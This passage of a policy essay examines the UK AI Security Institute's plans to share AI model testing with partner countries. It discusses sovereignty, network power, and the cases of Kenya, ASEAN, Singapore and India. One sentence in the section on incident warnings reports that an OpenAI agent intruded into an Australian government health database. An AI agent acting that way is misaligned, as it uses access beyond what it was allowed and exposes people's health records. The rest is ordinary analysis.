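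Washington could therefore defeat the rule by persuading five members to abandon it, perhaps by threatening tariffs. It has already linked technology cooperation with the UK to trade concessions on other subjects. The developer might also gamble that the members would give in first. If losing the model cost each country's businesses £1 billion a year, the eight countries would together lose £8 billion a year, while the developer would lose £2 billion. The members' position would be much better if a rival developer sold a similar model and accepted the rule, because businesses could switch and the first developer would lose its customers permanently. The coalition would have far more of this leverage if the EU joined, and the EU would expect a corresponding say over the rules.

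None of these tools can get a foreign evaluator into an American or Chinese laboratory against the host government's wishes. A coalition can't stop a training run, inspect the agents a developer uses for its own research, or find out about an incident the developer and its government keep secret. AISI's recent warnings are mostly about that stage of development, so a coalition would be weakest where AISI thinks the danger is growing fastest. Krasodomski's position is stronger here, because safeguards can apply during development only if the governments of the countries where developers work require or at least allow them.

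This suggests dividing the work by subject. The UK can agree procurement terms and shared tests with willing countries now, and focus its efforts with Washington and Beijing on the few things only they can provide, such as access during development and prompt warnings. It would help if the coalition wrote its definition of a serious incident early, because the American and Chinese officials who run the channel will need one too, and a short text that several countries already use would save them some work.

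The UK could also ask the US and China to pass on any warning that affects a third country. In September an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian government health database, and Australia isn't party to the channel between them. It might still hear from the US through the Five Eyes. Kenya and Brazil have no such arrangement, so they would depend on whatever the US or China chose to tell them.

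## What partner countries gain and give up

AISI could become another source of warnings for countries such as Kenya and Brazil. They should want this only if partners gain more from British help than they give up, which is the fourth premise of the UK's strategy. Governments tend to describe what they give up as sovereignty, which the G20's innovation ministers promised in September 2026 to preserve. Sovereignty has several meanings, and a shared standard can reduce one kind while increasing another.

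### Four meanings of sovereignty

Stephen Krasner, who analysed the conflicts over communications standards, later distinguished four meanings of the word "sovereignty" in *Sovereignty* (1999). The table applies them to a country that adopts a British AI test.

| Kind of sovereignty | Meaning | Effect of adopting the test |
|---|---|---|
| International legal | Other states recognise the country, and it can make agreements with them | None; the country exercises this sovereignty when it signs |
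| Westphalian | No outside body has authority inside the country | A loss only if the UK gains a say in the country's decisions |
| Domestic | The government has authority at home and can make its rules work | Usually a gain, because officials learn what a model can do |
| Interdependence | The state can control what crosses its borders | Little change; a test can't stop people downloading a model |

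In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". EU members, for example, voluntarily gave up some Westphalian sovereignty when they used their legal sovereignty to sign treaties that created a court with authority over them.

Regulatory sovereignty is a state's practical ability to choose, change and enforce its own rules, and it combines parts of Westphalian and domestic sovereignty. Whether a partner keeps it can depend on a detail of legal drafting. Suppose Norway allowed its hospitals to buy only models that pass the third edition of an AISI test. When AISI published a fourth edition, Norwegian officials could read it and decide whether to change the law. If the law instead required models to pass the latest edition, AISI could change Norway's rules by updating its website. This would save Norway some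 work, but it would give a British agency authority inside Norway.

### Consent without much choice

Krasner's 2001 essay also describes four ways states lose autonomy. Under a convention, a government accepts outside scrutiny whatever other governments do. Under a contract, it accepts limits only if the others keep their promises. Governments enter both voluntarily because they expect to gain. Coercion, in which a stronger state threatens a weaker one, and imposition, in which the weaker state is too weak to refuse, both leave the weaker state worse off. The UK's agreements on AI safety are voluntary, since a partner can turn them down without penalty.

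A voluntary standard can become hard to refuse. Grewal argues in *Network Power* (2008) that a standard becomes more valuable as more people use it, and that its growth can gradually eliminate the alternatives. People then adopt the standard mainly because others use it, as many do when they learn English. Each of them consents, but they may have had no say in which standard became dominant. Guzzini's review of the book (2009) describes this as participation that is chosen but not necessarily voluntary.

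Suppose ten small countries accept safety evidence in the same format. A developer earns £3 million a year in each and spends £4 million a year preparing one set of evidence for all ten. Nine of the countries then switch to a British format. The tenth hasn't changed its rules and nobody has threatened it, but the developer would now spend £4 million on evidence in the old format to earn £3 million, so it stops selling there. The tenth country will probably switch too. If one other country had kept the old format, the developer would have earned £6 million from the two and stayed.

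When nine out of ten countries have switched to the leading state's standards, the tenth country's choice doesn't fit Krasner's categories neatly. The country gains by switching, as it would from a convention or a contract, but it may still be worse off than before the other nine switched.

*Network power and global standardization* (Grewal, 2005) uses the idea of network power to explain the opposition to the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a proposed set of global rules on capital flows. OECD members negotiated the agreement among themselves in the 1990s and hoped that poorer countries would join later. Those countries would have been free to stay out, but critics expected investors to prefer countries that had joined. The negotiators gave up in 1998.

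AI testing has the same basic arrangement, because the Network's ten members are writing guidance that other countries may eventually need to follow. The Network has little network power so far, because the guidance is voluntary and individual tests go out of date so quickly that rivals get regular chances to replace them. Software and evidence formats last longer, so they are probably a bigger concern for a partner than any particular set of test questions.

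### Free testing for a country without an institute

Suppose a country of three million people has no testing institute, and AISI offers to evaluate new models for it free of charge. AISI would choose the tests, run them in English and send the health ministry a short summary.

The ministry would learn things it couldn't find out for itself. It would also gain some bargaining power, because it could ask a developer to fix a weakness before hospitals signed a contract, or buy from a competitor. In return, it would let AISI decide which risks and languages to test, who sees the raw results, and when to report. The country wasn't making these decisions before, so it loses very little at first, but it may lose the chance to make them later.

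A hypothetical example shows how much the terms matter. Each year developers offer the country's hospitals ten new AI systems. Nine are safe and would each save £3 million in their first year, while one has a flaw that would do £50 million of damage. Without tests, the ministry is better off refusing all ten, because accepting them would lose it £23 million. If AISI's tests catch the flaw 80% of the time and wrongly flag 5% of safe systems, the ministry can accept whatever passes. It can then expect to save £25.65 million a year and lose £10 million to missed flaws, for a net gain of about £15.7 million.

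Suppose instead that the hospitals use the systems in the local language, in which the flaw looks different and AISI's English tests catch it only 40% of the time. The expected damage rises to £30 million, and the ministry loses about £4.4 million a year. It would do better to refuse everything, but it can't tell this from the summary. The free tests are worth having only if they catch the flaw at least 49% of the time, so the ministry needs to know how well they work in its own language.

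Timing makes a smaller but still large difference. If the tests work as well as in the first example but the results arrive six months late, hospitals that wait for them lose half the first year's savings, and the net gain falls from £15.7 million to about £2.8 million.

Access to the raw results matters because the ministry may care about different risks from AISI. A model could fail because it is good at hacking, which may be tolerable in a system with no internet connection. A model could also pass every hacking test and still give dangerous advice about doses. If the ministry receives only a pass or a fail, it is mostly adopting AISI's judgement, whereas the logs and a few tests of its own choosing would let it examine the same evidence and reach a different decision.

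The ministry also needs some power to tell hospitals what to buy, because otherwise it can't make them follow even an excellent evaluation.

Finally, suppose the country built its own skills by hiring a local team for £5 million a year that would catch 70% of flaws, with the same rate of false alarms. The net gain would be about £5.7 million, much less than the free service provides. If the ministry had to refuse every system whenever AISI withdrew the service, the local team would be better value only if the service were unavailable in more than about 64% of years. A sensible ministry would therefore accept the free tests every year and never build a team, and would become dependent on AISI even though each decision was reasonable.

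A country could avoid this without paying for a full team. Three or four people who could read AISI's logs, run Inspect and repeat a sample of the tests might cost a tenth as much. They could check what the country was getting, and it could build its own team around them if the offer ended.

Burnham's November 2026 offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries is a real example. The Prime Minister's Office published no terms, so it isn't clear who would choose the tests, which languages AISI would cover, or what a partner would see. The same announcement also offered AI companies AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. AISI could therefore end up working for both the company selling a system and the country buying it, and the company may not want AISI to share embarrassing details with the country.

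The UK's terms with Canada suit a country that has its own AI safety institute. A country without one would have no staff to exchange and no evaluations to coordinate, so it would need different terms, including training for its first specialists.

### Kenya

Kenya is the only African member of the Network, and its government's stated ambitions are hard to reconcile with simply accepting other countries' standards. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) aims to make the country Africa's leading hub for AI model innovation and to protect national interests through "robust data sovereignty". At the launch, the minister William Kabogo promised that Kenyans would be "architects of our digital destiny", according to the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched at the KICC, Nairobi*.

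The EU and the German government paid to produce Kenya's national AI strategy, according to the Global Partnership's *Kenya launches national AI strategy*. Their funding shows that a country may need outside money even to plan for more independence. It doesn't mean they wrote the strategy, and the process included Kenyan consultation.

Membership of the Network has given Kenya useful evidence of how unreliable AI graders are in Kiswahili, which tens of millions of people speak across East Africa. Kenya has given up almost nothing in return, because the Network's guidance isn't binding.

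Kenya has gained less in skills, because other members seem to have run the models. Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to Belgium and the EU, argues with Ragnet in *AI sovereignty in Kenya* (2025) that the country's AI sovereignty depends on infrastructure, governance, data ownership and human capital. Of these, the Network mainly helps with governance. It could do much more for human capital if Kenyan staff ran the next exercise alongside the British or Singaporean team.

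Kenya is also keeping its laws separate from this technical work. In July 2026 it began consulting the public on a draft AI policy, and Kabogo told Kenyans that they could "simply adopt innovation" or "shape its future" (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026). A Senate committee then rejected an AI bill over fears that the bill's penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). The committee wants legislation to wait for the national policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). None of these accounts suggests that the Network influenced the decision.

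In September, Kenya also signed a joint declaration on responsible AI with Anthropic, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats (Whitehead 2026, in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Through a direct relationship with a developer, Kenya could receive warnings faster than the UK can pass them on. But it would then depend on the company for information about the company's own products, so a second opinion from AISI or the Network would be more valuable.

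The same month, Kenya was working on an AI safety declaration with several countries, including the UK and Australia. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya's particular concern is protecting children. None of the Network's published exercises was about that subject. The declaration would change what Kenya's partners measure if it led to tests of how chatbots treat Kenyan children, but a general statement alone would only give Kenya some visibility.

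Other African governments may prefer to build their own capacity. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes a new centre meant to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments. Countries that can't afford their own institutes could share the cost of testing through a regional centre, but the same questions would arise about who chooses the tests.

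### Southeast Asia and Singapore

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) shows that governments can refuse a much larger power's standards. In 2023 EU officials toured Asian capitals to encourage governments to adopt rules like those in the AI Act. Reuters reported a lukewarm response. It also reported that ASEAN was preparing a voluntary guide and had asked companies including Meta, IBM and Google for comments.

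ASEAN published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. It recommends that companies assess risks and decide how much human involvement an AI system needs, but it contains no bans or fines and leaves each country to make its own laws. This suited a group whose members range from Singapore to Laos and differ widely in their ability to enforce rules. It also suited the technology companies, so ASEAN was still subject to outside influence even though it had refused Europe's.

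ASEAN has kept the voluntary approach. It extended the guide to generative AI in January 2025, and later that year it agreed to set up its own AI safety network. Because the guide is voluntary, Vietnam was free to go further, and in December 2025 it passed an AI law that sorts systems by risk, broadly as the EU's does. ASEAN's experience suggests that a loose regional text protects regulatory sovereignty well but does little to make members' rules compatible.

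Singapore had a large part in shaping the guide. The four main components closely follow Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, first published in 2019. Singapore also hosted and chaired the meeting at which ministers launched the guide.

Singapore has done much the same in testing, through its Moonshot software and its leading role in the Network's joint exercises. In 2023 it worked with the American standards agency to map its testing framework, AI Verify, onto the American AI risk management framework, so that a company could use one set of evidence for both. Singapore therefore gained some interoperability with a great power without replacing its own framework.

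Singapore shows that a small country doesn't have to be a rule-taker. It has about six million people, less than a tenth of the UK's population. But it is unusual among small countries because it is rich, has strong universities, and started writing AI guidance before most governments had thought about it. Its agreement with the UK didn't stop it from signing the Call for Control, even though the UK didn't. Some of its ASEAN neighbours may see Singapore much as Singapore sees the UK, as a helpful partner whose methods they had little part in choosing.

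### India

India is large enough to set its own terms. When it hosted the AI summit in February 2026, it organised the work under seven themes, including skills, social inclusion, science and wider access to AI resources. Only one, on safe and trusted AI, was mainly about safety. India's *AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 had already listed "innovation over restraint" among their principles and advised against a separate AI law for now.

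Other countries share these priorities. The Center on International Cooperation notes that equitable access, control and accountability were among the main AI questions at the UN in September. A government that mainly wants cheap computing power and models that work in its languages gains fairly little from free tests for dangerous abilities. India got developers to promise better testing in more languages, which may be worth more to it than anything in the UK's offer.

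India isn't a member of the Network, but the Network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu. India benefits because it can use the published findings without accepting any obligations. However, it has no vote on which Indian languages the Network tests next or on who checks the answers. If developers came to treat the Network's language tests as sufficient, India might be left with a method that others chose for measuring how well AI serves its citizens. It could avoid this by joining the Network or by publishing better tests through its own AI safety institute.

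### The UK as a dependent partner

The UK has already had to rely on US permission for access to new AI models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it limited the model to American organisations. Stan reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked for new models to be withheld from AISI, and that a US official said the policy was for American review to come first for "every new frontier model". Earlier in the year, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

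This went beyond AISI. By July 2026 the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A British hospital or bank may therefore need US government approval before it can buy the best available system, however good AISI's tests are.

In Krasner's terms, the UK kept its legal sovereignty, since no American agency gained authority over British law, but it lost practical control. It couldn't examine a model that might soon affect British computers, and it regained access only because the US reversed its decision.

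Dependence can also affect a country's foreign policy. If Darren Jones was right about why the government might avoid the Call for Control, the UK gave up some of its freedom to disagree in exchange for early access to American models. A small country that relied on free British evaluations could be similarly tempted to go along if the UK asked for its support at the G20.

The UK is also affected by rules it does not make. British companies must follow the EU's AI Act when they sell AI systems to EU customers, but the UK no longer votes on EU law. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. For now, the UK will often depend on American rules to get such incidents reported, and on American willingness to share the information.

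British ministers could use this experience when designing their own offer. They know how much damage a sudden interruption can do and that a supplier may cause one for reasons unrelated to the partner.

### Does sharing increase a country's control?

Supporters of pooled testing judge sovereignty by what a government can actually do. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that most states can no longer achieve their aims alone, and that sovereignty now depends on taking part in the international arrangements that govern shared problems. On this view, a country that refuses British tests to protect its independence gains little independence, because it still has to accept developers' own claims about their models.

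This argument is convincing for countries that could not otherwise test AI systems. The small country in the example gained about £15.7 million a year from good free tests. Without them, it would realistically have had to refuse every system. Kenya learned something about Kiswahili that it would have struggled to discover alone.

Critics argue that, over time, the institutes that run the tests get better at testing and gain the experience to write the next standard, while the others get better at reading summaries. This can happen without anyone excluding Kenya, and Grewal's account of network power helps explain why Kenya might keep consenting to it.

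The supplier may also gain commercially. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, partly because this would give British testing firms "a distinct advantage". They cite a projection that the global market for AI assurance (checking and certifying AI systems) could reach $276 billion by 2030. Their advice makes sense for the UK, but a partner that trains its staff on Inspect may also be helping British firms win contracts in its own market.

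Much of the disagreement is about whether partners learn to do the work themselves. One check is whether a partner could run the shared tests without British help after three years, and whether it has ever changed any of them. Singapore would pass easily, but Kenya probably wouldn't yet, even though it has belonged to the Network since the beginning.

Premise 4 looks right so far, but mainly because partners have given up so little. None of these countries has given the UK authority over its own rules. ASEAN and India have kept their own approaches, and Kenya's senators are deciding on legislation themselves. A stronger test of the premise will come if partners start to write British methods into their laws and contracts, because leaving would then be harder.

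### Safeguards for partners

Partners can protect themselves in several ways, which work best in combination.

| Safeguard | What it gives the partner | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A vote in drafting | A chance to change or block the text | Worth little without staff to study the drafts |
| Local-language tests | Evidence about how its own people will use a model | Needs native speakers, because AI graders make more mistakes in some languages |
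| Open tools | Software it can inspect, change and keep | It has to maintain its own version |
| Access to data | The means to reach its own conclusions | Developers may refuse, and some results are dangerous to share |
| Review dates | A regular chance to renegotiate | Easy to ignore if the agreement continues automatically |
| The right to add stricter rules | Freedom to protect its people better than the common minimum | Developers may leave a small market |

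A vote won't do much to protect a country with one overworked official. A smaller role with real work, such as leading the tests in its own language, might give it more influence. The UK could pay for this from AISI's budget. If two Kenyan testers cost £200,000 a year between them, that would be about 0.3% of AISI's £66 million.

An agreement should expire on its review date unless both governments renew it. If it continues until somebody objects, a partner that wants changes has to start an argument with a country whose help it still needs. Automatic expiry means the UK also has to come back and ask what the partner wants changed. The partner would still need a few months' notice and a copy of the software, or expiry would be a bigger threat to it than to the UK.

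Partners keep the legal right to add stricter rules, but network power makes that right less useful in practice. In the earlier example, the developer stopped selling to the only country that used its own format. Small countries could reduce this risk by agreeing on the same extra tests, perhaps through ASEAN or a regional centre like Eswatini's. A partner can also bargain for better terms from AISI if it could turn to China's training workshops or another member of the Network instead, like the partner with a rival offer in the game with two standards.

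Access to data probably matters most in the early years, because a partner that can see the logs can check whether the other safeguards are working. It is also the hardest safeguard for the UK to promise, because a developer that lets AISI test an unreleased model may not want the results sent to a dozen governments. AISI could ask for permission to share results when it negotiates access to each model, and tell partners in advance which results the developer won't let it share. AISI needs much less cooperation from developers to test models already on sale or free to download, so it could start by giving partners all of those logs except details that would help an attacker.
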